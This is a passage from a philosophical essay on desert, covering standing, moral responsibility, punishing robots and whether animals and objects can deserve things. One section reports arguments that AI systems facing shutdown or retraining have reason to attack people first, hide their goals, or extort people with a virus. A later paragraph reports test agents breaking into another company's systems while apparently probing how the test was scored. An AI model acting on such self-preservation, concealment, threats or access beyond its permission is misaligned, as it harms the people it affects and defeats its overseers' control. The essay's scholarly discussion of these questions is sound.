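Standing has a better connection with desert because it helps explain why Jones, rather than any passer-by, may complain when he doesn't get the raise he deserves. The value-based account could not easily explain this. But standing can't be the ground of his desert. Jones and his laziest colleague have the same authority to make demands, so standing doesn't explain why Jones deserves more. It resembles moral status in that everyone has it equally.

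The ability to give reasons also cannot be the ground of desert. Suppose two students write equally good papers and both get a C by mistake. One argues well for a higher grade, while the other is too shy to speak up. They deserve the same grade, because the reasons the first student gives are facts about her paper, and they would be true even if she had kept quiet. A firefighter who dies in a fire can also deserve a medal, though she can no longer ask for it.

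### Legal rights for the sake of peace

Some writers now argue that AI systems should have rights because of their power. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. They think these rights would make human beings safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or matter morally.

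They have in mind AI systems that plan strategically and have goals their owners don't share. The law treats such a system as property that its owner may switch off or retrain, which gives the system reason to attack first. They model this as a game with made-up payoffs. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5,000 instead of 3,000, or 1,000 instead of nothing), so both attack and end up with less than if neither had.

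A right against deletion would not reliably solve this. Salib and Goldstein treat it as a transfer from humans to AIs. If humans go on exploiting AIs but give up 1,500 of the 5,000 they gain, the AIs get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if humans could gain only 3,999, no transfer would work, because giving the AIs more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than 3,000.

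Contracts are different because both sides gain from a trade. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

The model leaves out the possibility that people, and perhaps AIs, care less about later gains. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that allowing for this would generally just mean more trades are necessary. That isn't always true with their numbers. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is better again. They call the numbers schematic, and larger gains from each trade would restore their result. But the argument requires both sides to be patient or the trades to be valuable.

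It also requires the two sides to be reasonably well matched. The paper calls weak AI systems "too weak to care much about", since humans can control them whatever the systems want. For moderately powerful systems, the reasoning is much like that in the example of the ten units. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, and the two sides can share the 20 per cent that peace would save. An AI that could defeat humanity without losing anything would have no such reason to bargain, and humans would then be in the position of Hume's weak creatures.

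Salib and Goldstein think that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before this happened, because even an AI far more capable than people might gain from hiring them. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 to do her tax return, because the half hour she would need to do it herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its machines for the same reason. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve.

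Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a similar case. An AI that fears its owners will shut it down or change it has reason to hide what it wants, while one with legal rights could pursue its goals openly and trade for what it needs. He distinguishes this from arguments about AI welfare, and adds a separate moral argument that it seems arbitrary to give human preferences more weight than those of equally sophisticated AIs. That argument concerns what AIs want rather than what they have done, so it isn't about desert either.

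Steven Byrnes replied to Barnett that giving burglars the money would also stop them from sneaking around. Whatever the law forbids, he argued, an AI that wants it will look for ways to get it. An AI that is allowed to own property might still gain from secretly releasing a virus, since AIs don't get sick. Barnett answered that people also want different things and mostly live in peace, because law and trade make peace benefit them. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would usually get more of them by buying and selling than by stealing and risking deactivation.

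Byrnes thought this relied too much on human psychology, since most people strongly want to fit in with those around them. He also pointed out that a bargain can be extortion. An AI might offer not to release a virus if people doubled its wealth, and both sides would be better off than if it carried out the threat. Paying may be prudent, though another AI could make the same threat five minutes later. Even if it is, nobody would say the first AI deserved the money.

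Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could help some AIs become dangerous. They suggest making the rights conditional on duties, such as not using wealth to gain the means of harming people. An AI with property and contracts could lose them, so it has more to fear from a court than an AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway.

Legal rights may also do little for the AI that holds them. Carl Shulman, in a podcast interview quoted by the forum user rgb, imagines an AI whose programming makes it send every dollar it receives to the company that created it. He says its rights would be "empty shells" and would mainly give the company more power. Such an AI might be able to press a claim in court and win, but only its maker would benefit.

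The argument from peace gives no reason to protect an AI that can suffer but is too weak to threaten anyone, though arguments from welfare might. The argument from peace can also support rights for an AI that has never done anything to deserve them. This is not an objection to Salib and Goldstein, because they are trying to prevent a war, not to reward anyone.

### What the rescuers can defend

The paid rescuer has the most power over the trapped man before she has done anything, because once he is out he can leave without paying. If power were the ground of desert, she would deserve the most before the rescue and much less after it. The city will need her again, so she can still threaten to resign, but that gives the city a reason to keep her happy whether or not she found anyone. She also has standing, so she can demand her wages and complain if the city cheats her, but she deserves a medal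 because of what she did in the rubble, and she would deserve it even if she never asked for it.

The dog can refuse to search until it gets its ball, but its handler can always find another dog. Hume would say that we should treat it kindly but owe it nothing in justice. If it is enough for a representative to defend the dog's claims, the handler can demand food, rest and a decent retirement for it, since these would serve its interests. But speaking up for the dog can't make it deserve something for finding the survivor. Something about the dog or its search must already make it deserving.

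The robot can't resist anyone, and it makes no demands. Its manufacturer could program it to stay in its box until someone pays. That would give it about as much power as a car park barrier, but it wouldn't deserve any more than before. It also has no known interests for a representative to defend.

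## Whether a deserver must be responsible for what it did

If a manufacturer programmed the search robot to wait in its box for payment, and a trapped man died in the meantime, people would blame the manufacturer. The robot doesn't seem responsible for staying in the box. Many philosophers think that deserving anything requires responsibility. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Responsibility Principle, someone deserves a thing on a certain basis only if she is responsible for that basis.

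If a deserver must be responsible for what it did, then only responsible agents, beings that others can rightly hold to account for what they do, could deserve anything. This would quickly settle most questions about non-humans. Hammers and coastlines could not deserve anything, dogs probably could not, and a robot could only if it were a responsible agent.

But "responsible" has several meanings. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian has caused the injury, is to blame for it, and has to pay compensation and go to prison. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* calls these causal responsibility, moral responsibility and liability. Worn brakes can also cause an accident, but nobody thinks the brakes are to blame. Defenders of the principle mean moral responsibility. If causal responsibility were enough, the principle would exclude very little, and the search robot would meet it because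 it caused the survivor's rescue.

Being responsible for an act is also different from acting responsibly. *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice* (Knight, 2011) gives the example of someone who agrees to feed a neighbour's cat. If she deliberately lets the cat go hungry, she is as responsible for that as she would have been for feeding it, which is why she can deserve blame.

Many cases support the principle. A student who copied an excellent paper from the internet doesn't deserve a good grade for it, and someone who was insane when he committed a crime doesn't deserve punishment. But even if the principle is true, it can't fully explain why innocent people don't deserve punishment. It seems to explain why an innocent man doesn't deserve to hang even if hanging him would deter criminals, since he isn't responsible for the fact that it would deter them. But suppose he worked for years to become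 a famous singer, and hanging a celebrity would be an especially good deterrent. He is then partly responsible for the deterrent effect, and he still doesn't deserve to hang.

### The argument that nobody deserves anything

Some passages in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* suggest an argument that leads from the principle to a startling conclusion:

1. People's genes, early training and surroundings determine everything they do and every quality they have.
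2. Nobody is responsible for her genes, early training or surroundings.
3. So nobody is responsible for anything she does or any quality she has.
4. Someone deserves a thing on a certain basis only if she is responsible for that basis.
5. So nobody deserves anything.

Rawls may not have accepted all of this. He was discussing how a society should distribute wealth and opportunities, and he thought it shouldn't favour people for advantages they got by luck.

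Another version of the argument adds the premise that someone who deserves a thing because of some quality must also deserve that quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the cellist Mstislav Rostropovich. On this argument, he deserves praise for his musical talent only if he deserves the talent, and he can't deserve a talent he was born with.

Robert Nozick and Alan Zaitchik both stated this extra premise in order to reject it. If Rostropovich had to deserve his talent, he would have to deserve it on some further basis, then deserve that basis too, and so on without end. Nobody could meet this demand, not even someone who had somehow created all her own talents. The premise therefore rules out desert whatever the facts about genes and upbringing, and we have no reason to accept it unless we already think desert is impossible.

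Without the extra premise, Rostropovich can deserve praise for playing well even though he doesn't deserve his talent, as long as he is responsible for how he plays. Step 3 denies that he is, but it follows from the first two steps only if nobody can be responsible for the results of causes they aren't responsible for. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, reject that assumption. On their view, Rostropovich is responsible for a performance if he chose to give it, understood what he was doing and could respond to reasons for playing differently. Free will sceptics, who think nobody is morally responsible for anything, accept step 3, but they can still avoid the conclusion if step 4 is false.

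### Innocent victims

Step 4 is the Responsibility Principle, and there are good counterexamples to it. In one of Feldman's cases, a fast food restaurant carelessly serves bad hamburgers and many customers get food poisoning. The sick customers deserve an apology, a refund and some compensation. Their desert base is that the restaurant's carelessness harmed them, and they aren't responsible for that. Likewise, someone who has suffered a gross insult deserves an apology, and a child who gets a painful illness deserves his parents' care and sympathy.

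A defender could weaken the principle to require only that somebody, not necessarily the deserver, be responsible for the desert base. The restaurant is responsible for the poisoning, and whoever insulted the woman is responsible for the insult. But there may be nobody responsible for the child's illness. Knight points out that compensating someone struck by a meteorite can't be a response to anyone's responsibility. The victim's injuries are no less serious than the diners', and she had no more control over them than they had over theirs.

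Saul Smilansky defends a different connection between desert and responsibility. He thinks everyone deserves a baseline of well-being, and that people can stop deserving it only by being responsible for something. In his example, a chemical factory pollutes a town's air. The residents did nothing to deserve bad air, and this lack of responsibility helps explain why they deserve compensation.

Vilhauer (2009), in *Free Will Skepticism and Personhood as a Desert Base*, replies that this explanation doesn't work for everything people deserve. A resident who had recklessly burned a polluting fuel might deserve bad air, so it makes sense to mention that the others did not. But everyone deserves to be treated by courts as innocent until proven guilty, and nothing a person could conceivably do would make her deserve otherwise. If a court wrongs her in this way, adding that she did nothing to deserve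 it explains nothing.

Even where Smilansky's explanation works, it gives up the original principle. The residents can now deserve clean air or compensation without being responsible for anything, and responsibility matters only because it can make them lose what they would otherwise deserve. Infants and animals would benefit from this if they have a baseline too, because a being that can't be responsible for anything can't lose its baseline in this way. Knight goes further and argues that even someone whose own negligence has left her in desperate need may deserve help.

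Other defenders keep the principle and narrow what they mean by desert. Louis Pojman distinguished desert from merit. On his view, any quality that makes a response appropriate is a basis for merit, whether or not the person is responsible for it. Desert is the kind of merit that requires responsibility. A beautiful face can merit admiration and a sick child can merit care, but neither response is deserved. Similarly, some philosophers say the principle holds for "moral" desert and the counterexamples involve only "nonmoral" desert.

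The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls both proposals ad hoc. Competent speakers say without hesitation that the child deserves care, and it would be morally wrong for the parents to refuse it. A separate word for desert that requires responsibility can be useful, but Pojman's distinction doesn't reduce what anyone ought to do for the child. If we adopted it, we would have to ask which non-humans can merit things as well as which can deserve them.

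### Desert without free will

Vilhauer thinks people would still deserve many things even if free will sceptics are right. He accepts that people deserve praise, blame, reward and punishment for their actions only if they are morally responsible for them. But he thinks being a person is enough to deserve respect, rights, equal treatment before the law, and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends.

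A critic could say that being a person makes someone deserving only if she is responsible for having become one. Vilhauer answers that nobody could be responsible for that. She would have had to choose to become a person, or at least have had the kind of mind that responsibility requires, and in either case she would already have been a person.

A critic who says that all persons are responsible for what they do is harder to answer. Persons can act for reasons, and some philosophers think free will is just the ability to do that. Vilhauer uses Harry Frankfurt's idea of a "wanton", which acts on its desires but never cares which of them it acts on. Frankfurt thought wantons were neither persons nor morally responsible. Vilhauer agrees that they aren't responsible but thinks they are persons, because it would be wrong to deny them a fair trial or use them as mere tools. If he is right, something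 can act for reasons and deserve respect without being responsible. But someone who shares Frankfurt's view of persons will say that Vilhauer has assumed what he needed to prove.

John Martin Fischer argues that persons must be suitable objects of attitudes such as love, respect, gratitude and resentment, and that being a suitable object of these attitudes makes someone responsible. Vilhauer replies that love and respect don't presuppose responsibility, though he concedes that gratitude and resentment probably do. Tom can respect Tim for his courage while knowing that Tim was born brave and did nothing to become so.

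We can also judge character without blaming anyone for it. Childhood abuse can make a person cruel. Vilhauer thinks it is a mistake to blame such a person for his cruelty, but we can still recognise that he is cruel, warn people about him and urge him to get therapy.

This view has difficulty explaining wages, because all persons are equally persons, yet some seem to deserve more pay. Vilhauer borrows Rawls's idea of people who choose rules without knowing their own place in society, and who know only that they are persons. Rawls thought they would allow some people to have more if this made the worst off better off. If higher pay encourages hard work, and hard work benefits the worst off, then hard workers deserve higher pay under those rules. Their work only determines whom the rule pays, and isn't the desert base. Incentives don't require free will either, since the prospect of higher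 pay can be one of the causes of someone's hard work.

This comes close to Rawls's view that people are entitled to what just rules promise them. Vilhauer still prefers the word "desert" because people can be entitled to things for no good reason, as the vicious grandson was to his inheritance, whereas being a person is a morally important reason for equal treatment. Most philosophers would use the term "moral status" for the equal respect that Vilhauer describes. Whichever term is used, people are owed this respect because they are persons, which they aren't responsible for being.

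### Where responsibility matters

The principle seems to be true of some things that people deserve and false of others. Feinberg's idea that treatment expresses an attitude can help explain which. Blame is a response to what someone chose to do, or carelessly failed to do, so it is inappropriate if she wasn't responsible. Punishment expresses blame, and moral praise is also a response to someone's choices, so both require responsibility too. But compassion is a response to what has happened to someone, and respect for persons to what they are. Compensation makes up for a loss, which the victim may have had no control over.

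Admiring someone doesn't always mean giving them credit. We can admire a singer's voice as we admire a landscape, and it doesn't matter that she was born with it. If we admire her for practising through a long illness, we are giving her credit, and we would take it back if we found out that she hadn't practised.

Responsibility isn't enough to make someone deserve something good, even where it is necessary. Miller thinks the mastermind of a bank robbery deserves a bigger share of the money than the getaway driver. Knight disagrees, and says a judge would treat the mastermind's role as a reason for a longer sentence. The mastermind's greater responsibility for the robbery could make him deserve more punishment, but not more money.

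### Punishing machines

Punishment is the clearest case where desert requires responsibility, so it is also where autonomous machines cause the most trouble. Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) argues against weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths like these, and he considers who that could be.

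Sparrow argues that the programmers of an autonomous weapon may not have been able to predict what it would do, because its purpose is to decide for itself. The officer who ordered its use didn't choose the target. An army could announce that officers will always take responsibility, but then it would sometimes punish them for things they couldn't control. The weapon did choose the target, but it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's argument the classic statement of the problem, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* names it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

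*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) mentions two replies that put the responsibility back on people. Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap will exist only if designers choose to leave one, and that designers should take responsibility for what they make. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it.

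Sætra's reply works well for reckless officers, since someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't excuse himself by saying that the tiger chose whom to bite. It works less well for an officer who had excellent evidence that the weapon was safer than human soldiers. If the weapon kills the wrong people in a way nobody could have foreseen, he took a reasonable risk that turned out badly, and it would be unfair to blame him as if he had ordered the killings. A critic of Sparrow can accept this and deny that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death in a war, though the families of the dead soldiers will probably find that very hard to accept.

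In his article on the "retribution gap", Danaher cites psychological evidence that when people suffer harm, they look for a guilty party and want that party punished because it deserves to be. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but they will usually lack the knowledge and intentions that guilt requires. Their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. People will therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

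He distinguishes this from a gap in compensation, which is easier to fill. The law can make manufacturers pay for accidents that weren't their fault, or an insurance fund can pay the victims. This is possible because a victim can deserve compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Blame can't be transferred in the same way, since an insurer can pay a driver's damages but can't be guilty in his place.

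Danaher admits that someone who believes people should get the punishment they deserve has no reason to regret the gap in itself, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries that frustrated people may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts. A company might also make its robots look more human so that customers would blame the robots instead of the company.

One proposal is to hold companies responsible for their robots as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. The companies would know this in advance and have a reason to be careful. Danaher thinks this might work but points to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Americans executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he may not have known about the crimes. If so, a rule meant to ensure that someone was responsible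 led to the execution of a man who didn't deserve it.

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, thinks people should learn to control the wish to punish. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Kraaijeveld argues that anger evolved because punishing wrongdoers had useful effects, such as deterring them. He concludes that the feeling that a punishment is right whatever its effects is poor evidence that it is right. He compares such feelings to unconscious prejudices, which people can't simply stop having but can learn not to act on.

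This is good advice for anyone tempted to attack the vans. But the argument doesn't depend on the wrongdoer being a machine, so if it succeeds, it also weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that human criminals deserve punishment. Someone who wants to keep that belief can still criticise the attacks on the simpler ground that a van isn't guilty of anything.

### Agents made by others

One reason to think a machine can never be responsible is that other people decided what it would be like. The American philosopher Derk Pereboom has used similar reasoning to argue that human beings aren't responsible either, at least in the sense that would make them deserve blame. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons, after thinking it over, and acts on desires he endorses.

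In the first version, neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and make him reason selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason that way and then left him alone. In the third, strict training at home and in his community had the same effect before he was old enough to resist it. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next is big enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth version either, and that if our world is like that one, nobody is responsible for what they do.

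Some compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. They may say that in the first version the scientists are the ones acting, or that it matters in the first two that someone deliberately made Plum selfish. The second suggestion would count against machines being responsible, since their makers also have purposes. But if a bolt of lightning had altered Plum's brain in the same way at birth, it is hard to see why he would be any more to blame.

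Michael McKenna, another compatibilist, gives a bolder answer that starts from the fourth version. The ordinary Plum in that version understands that murder is wrong and could have responded to reasons against it, so it is far from obvious that he isn't responsible. If the four versions don't differ in any important way, we should be open to the idea that Plum is responsible in all of them. The scientists would also be to blame, but that needn't reduce Plum's guilt.

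If Pereboom is right, neither people nor robots deserve blame. If McKenna is right, a robot's having designers doesn't excuse it, as long as it has the abilities that make Plum responsible. So on both views, the fact that robots are designed is no reason to treat them differently from people. As far as anyone knows, the search robot lacks those abilities, since nothing suggests it understands why leaving a man in the rubble would be wrong. In 2016, Danaher doubted that robots would have anything that worked like human beliefs and intentions. That is less certain now that some AI systems write out plans and give reasons for them, though a system can state a reason without being able to care about it.

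### The urge to punish

Lima and colleagues tested whether people want to punish machines. They recruited 3,315 US residents online and gave each a short story, set in medicine or war, in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm. The culprit was either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Participants rated how responsible the culprit was, how much it should be punished and how aware it was of what it did. They used four-point scales that, judging by the averages, ran from 0 to 3.

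| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish the machines less than the humans, but still considerably, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. It made little difference whether the machine was a program or a robot. Participants blamed autonomous machines somewhat more than supervised ones. They also held others responsible, such as the manufacturer.

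Participants whose story was about a machine answered general questions about what punishing such a machine would achieve, then read the story. On average, they said punishment would neither serve as retribution nor deter the machine, though they thought the machine could learn from its mistakes. They also opposed letting machines own property or have the physical independence that criminal punishment seems to require. A smaller study of 244 people, chosen to resemble the US population, had similar results.

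At least some participants who wanted to punish a machine seem to have meant punishment in the ordinary sense, not just correcting a fault as an engineer might. Participants who thought that punishment would deter the machine or serve as retribution wanted to punish it more (the correlations were 0.34 and 0.28). Those who thought it could reform didn't want to punish it any more than the others did (−0.02).

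The stories were short, and Lima and colleagues didn't control how people pictured the machines. A substantial number of participants also assigned no punishment. In any case, a survey can show that people want to punish a machine but not that it deserves punishment, just as the popularity of a lynching doesn't show that the victim was guilty. The participants' answers suggest that many of them would agree. Eng and Yam report other experiments in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, in which people punished machines for wrongdoing but were less satisfied that justice had been done than when they punished human beings. One explanation is that punishment is meant to make a guilty person feel the wrong he did, and people doubt that a machine feels anything.

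A real case raises the same issue. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They caused the break-in, and in some sense they did it for a purpose. Whether they deserved blame depends on whether they could understand that Hugging Face had a claim to be left alone and could have held back for that reason, which their ability to plan a break-in doesn't show.

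The people who designed and ran the test can deserve blame. How much they deserve depends on what they could have foreseen, what precautions they took and whether the test was worth the risk. Many people usually share such decisions, so each may deserve only a little blame, and the total may be less than the public thinks the break-in warrants. But if the break-in cost Hugging Face money, the company, like the poisoned diners, could deserve compensation before anyone had worked out who was to blame.

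### Responsibility in the rubble

The paid rescuer knew the danger, could have refused, and went in to save someone. Unless the free will sceptics are right, she is responsible for the rescue and deserves praise and gratitude for it. She gets credit for what she did with her courage, even if she was born brave. If the sceptics are right, she still deserves respect as a person, and on Vilhauer's view she also deserves her wage if just rules provide for it.

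The dog probably isn't responsible for the find in the way that moral praise requires. If it had gone to sleep outside, its handler might have been annoyed, but it would have been silly to think the dog was guilty of letting a man die. But the dog can deserve care for its cut paws, as the sick child does, without being responsible for anything.

The robot can't deserve moral praise for the rescue unless it could also have deserved blame for a failure, and nothing known about it suggests that it could. If it had brought a wall down on the survivor, the blame would have fallen on whoever sent it in carelessly, or on nobody. It doesn't deserve compensation or care for its scraped casing, because as far as anyone can tell the damage was a loss only to its owner. If Vilhauer is right that gratitude presupposes responsibility, the survivor's gratitude to the robot is a mistake, though he has good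 reason to be glad that it found him.

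## Whether animals, places and objects can deserve

People say that a dog deserves a treat, an ancient city deserves preservation, and a painting deserves admiration. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds an ecosystem that deserves restoration and the scene of a massacre that deserves demolition. The city and the painting aren't responsible for anything and have no welfare, so if these remarks are literally true, desert doesn't always require responsibility or welfare.

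The conservative view, as McLeod calls it, is that only humans can deserve anything. In his earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes three things defenders of this view can say about "The dog deserves a treat". They can call it meaningless, because the idea of desert doesn't apply to dogs. They can call it meaningful but false. Or they can say it is true but really means something else, perhaps that the owner deserves the pleasure of giving the treat, or that a treat will reinforce the dog's good behaviour.

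### Testing the translations

The first answer is hard to believe, because people can disagree about what the dog deserves, give reasons, and understand each other. One member of a family might think it deserves a treat because it barked when the kitchen caught fire, while another disagrees because it barks at the cooker every night.

The second answer allows for this disagreement, but it also makes "The dog doesn't deserve a beating" true only in the trivial sense that a doormat doesn't deserve one either. A conservative can reply that beating a dog is wrong because of the dog's moral status, which has nothing to do with desert. That is a good reply about the beating, but it doesn't account for the treat, which seems to depend on what this particular dog has done.

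The third answer is more promising, but a good translation should be true in the same situations as the original sentence. A translation about what the owner deserves fails this test, because an owner who has neglected his dog all week deserves no pleasure, but the dog may still deserve a treat for waking him during a fire. The translation about reinforcement also fails. A trainer who wants a puppy to sit may wait until it happens to sit and then give it a biscuit. This reinforces sitting, though nobody thinks the puppy deserved the biscuit. And if a vet is about to put down an old guide dog, there is no later behaviour to reinforce, but its owner may still feel that it deserves a steak.

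A painting and its painter may deserve different amounts of admiration, so "the painting deserves admiration" doesn't have to mean that the painter does. A painter who has to hold the brush in her teeth may deserve great admiration for a poor painting, and the best part of a good painting may come from an accidental ink spill. McLeod also mentions the Olympic Peninsula, which people say deserves our respect even though no artist made it.

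The ancient city is a harder case. Perhaps people deserve the chance to see it, but suppose it stands on an island nobody will ever visit again, and the last person to leave thinks of smashing it up for fun. Many people would say that the city deserves better. A conservative could translate this more loosely as the claim that there is good reason to preserve the city because of its age and beauty. This translation is difficult to fault, but it works equally well for the student who deserves an A. There is good reason to give her one because of her excellent work, and nobody concludes from this that students don't really deserve their grades.

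McLeod thinks it is up to conservatives to supply the translations, and so far they haven't found good ones. But the way people talk isn't strong evidence either. For example, people say that a mole that has changed colour deserves a doctor's attention, but they don't mean that fairness to the mole requires it.

McLeod's other argument is better. The ability to reason, or to feel pleasure and pain, is probably what makes people able to deserve things, rather than the biological fact of being human. Some animals have at least one of these abilities. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a "supervitamin" and begins to write poetry and discuss its plans for the summer. If the poems were good, the dog would deserve a prize for them as much as any human poet.

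### Feinberg's interest principle

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) asked what kinds of things can have rights. He thought it was obvious that normal adults can, and absurd to say that a rock has rights, even if we ought to handle it carefully. He worked out his principle by considering the disputed case of animals.

Almost everyone agrees that cruelty to animals is wrong. But a duty that concerns an animal need not be a duty to the animal, just as a duty to keep off a lawn isn't a duty to the grass. The law professor Louis Schwartz thought that cruelty laws protect the feelings of people who can't bear to think of a tortured dog. Feinberg found this far-fetched, because those same people would insist that the law is there for the dog. He also thought it hard to explain why they would be so upset unless they believed the dog deserved protection for its own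 sake.

Many philosophers had argued that animals can't have rights because they can't claim them. Feinberg thought that representatives could do this for animals, as they do for babies. A dog can't hire or instruct a lawyer, but courts sometimes appoint lawyers even for defendants who don't want one. People also leave money in their wills for the care of a pet, and if the trustee embezzles it, someone else can go to court on the pet's behalf.

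The philosopher H. J. McCloskey had a different objection. He argued that representing someone means representing their interests, and that animals have none. Feinberg thought the first claim was an important insight and the second was wrong. He called the Taj Mahal a "mere thing" because it has no wishes, urges or aims, and so has no good of its own, however valuable it is to others. A custodian may be employed to look after it, but does so for the nation's pride and the visitors' pleasure, not for the building's own sake. Many animals do have appetites and simple purposes, and the trustee's job is to see that the pet gets what is good for it.

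Feinberg concluded that only beings that have interests, or can have them, can have rights. He added that a being without interests couldn't benefit from a right. His argument shows that a dog can have rights. To show that it does have them, he needed the further moral premise that we owe animals decent treatment for their own sakes, which he suspected most people already accept.

The principle is also about rights rather than desert in general. Feinberg allowed that things other than persons can be deserving, so he could deny that the Taj Mahal has a right to repairs and still agree that it deserves them.

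### What is good for an engine, a tree and a dog

Trees are a difficult case for Feinberg, who accepted that they aren't mere things but denied that they have interests. People say that sunlight is good for a tree, just as they say that a certain paint is good for a wall. He thought "need" was ambiguous in the same way as "good for". A car needs oil to run, but running out is no tragedy for the car. If a car needs a wash, we direct any sympathy or reproach at its owner, whereas if a child needs a meal, we sympathize with the child. Feinberg argued that the needs of trees are like those of cars, because people decide what a tree's functions are.

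This last step is doubtful. Oil is good for an engine because the people who use it want it to run. If a sculptor wants the engine to rust so it can be displayed, oil is no longer good for it, though the engine itself hasn't changed. But starving a dog is bad for the dog, even if its owner wants it too weak to run away. Trees are like dogs in this respect. A drought harms a tree whether or not anyone wanted it to grow, and trees took up water long before there were people to give them functions.

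Feinberg drew some of his evidence from gardening. When a gardener pinches off dead flowers, people say the bush flourishes, even though she is blocking its tendency to produce seeds. So he thought the gardener's interest in flowers was what really flourished. But gardeners also complain that weeds are flourishing. Feinberg's explanation, that this is irony or metaphor, isn't very convincing.

Many environmental philosophers don't think that moral consideration requires feeling. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj list some of their proposals in *Consider the Xenobot*. Kenneth Goodpaster thinks being alive is enough, while Harley Cahen thinks a thing must genuinely pursue goals. Lawrence Johnson bases moral consideration on life processes that keep a whole viable, and he thinks species and ecosystems have interests too. Feinberg thought that individual elephants have interests but their species doesn't,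 and that people owe it to future human beings to protect the species.

Feinberg also had a better reason for leaving out trees. He argued that interests are made up of desires and aims, which require something like beliefs. A tree can't want water, so going without it can't frustrate the tree. His critics can accept all this and still say that drought is bad for the tree in a way that matters morally. They then have to explain why harm to a tuberculosis bacterium, which thrives in human lungs, doesn't matter morally too. They can say that the bacterium's good counts for a little and the patient's for far more, but many people will doubt that the bacterium's good counts at all.

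*All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) raises a related problem for Kagan, who defines desires by the behaviour they tend to produce. Moss grows away from the sun, towards the damp, dark places where it thrives, so by that definition it may have desires. Kagan replies that plants don't care what happens to them. Brouwer and van der Deijl agree, but they think caring matters morally only if it is experienced.

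Hoły-Łuczaj goes further than most environmental philosophers by arguing that physical artefacts have an interest in continuing to exist as what they are, because people can affect them. But people can affect any physical object within reach, so this argument would also give landmines interests. If someone breaks up a chair for firewood, it stops being a chair, but it is hard to see who is worse off except people who wanted to use it.

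### Worthy of a response or owed a benefit

One way to explain all these cases is that "deserve" covers two relations. The right qualities can make anything worthy of a response, such as attention or, in the painting's case, admiration. A thing can also be owed a benefit, as the dog is owed its dinner, but only if it can benefit.

This explains why neglecting a painting differs from neglecting a dog. If a fine painting hangs unseen in a dark corridor for a century, that is a pity, but nobody has wronged the painting. Someone who shuts a dog in the same corridor for two days without food has wronged the dog. The proposal also explains how Big Ben and the Grand Canyon can deserve protection when they can neither reason nor feel, which McLeod leaves open. It also explains how the mole can be worthy of attention without being owed any.

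On the other hand, "deserve" doesn't seem to have two meanings. "The film deserves an award and so does its director" is an ordinary remark, whereas "The river has a bank and so does the high street" is a joke, because "bank" changes meaning halfway through. The claims about the film and the director also have the same three parts: the thing that deserves, what it deserves, and why.

The proposal also has trouble with some cases. A burglar deserves prison, which is neither a benefit nor merely an attitude. The city deserves preservation, which is a form of treatment but doesn't benefit the city. Feinberg's distinction between basic and derived deserts helps with the second case. The city is worthy of admiration, and preserving it is a fitting way to express that admiration. Similarly, tearing down a building where a massacre took place may express horror at the massacre without punishing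 the building.

Desert is probably better described as a single relation, being worthy of a response. Some deservers can also be better or worse off, and for them the fitting response may include doing something for them or to them, and failing to do it may wrong them. This account covers the film and its director, and the burglar. It also keeps what was useful in the proposal, since nobody can wrong a painting. Anyone who agrees with Hobbes that only what is due to someone is deserved will call the painting merely worthy, but that disagreement is about when to use the word "deserve" and doesn't change how anyone should treat paintings or dogs.

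### The dead

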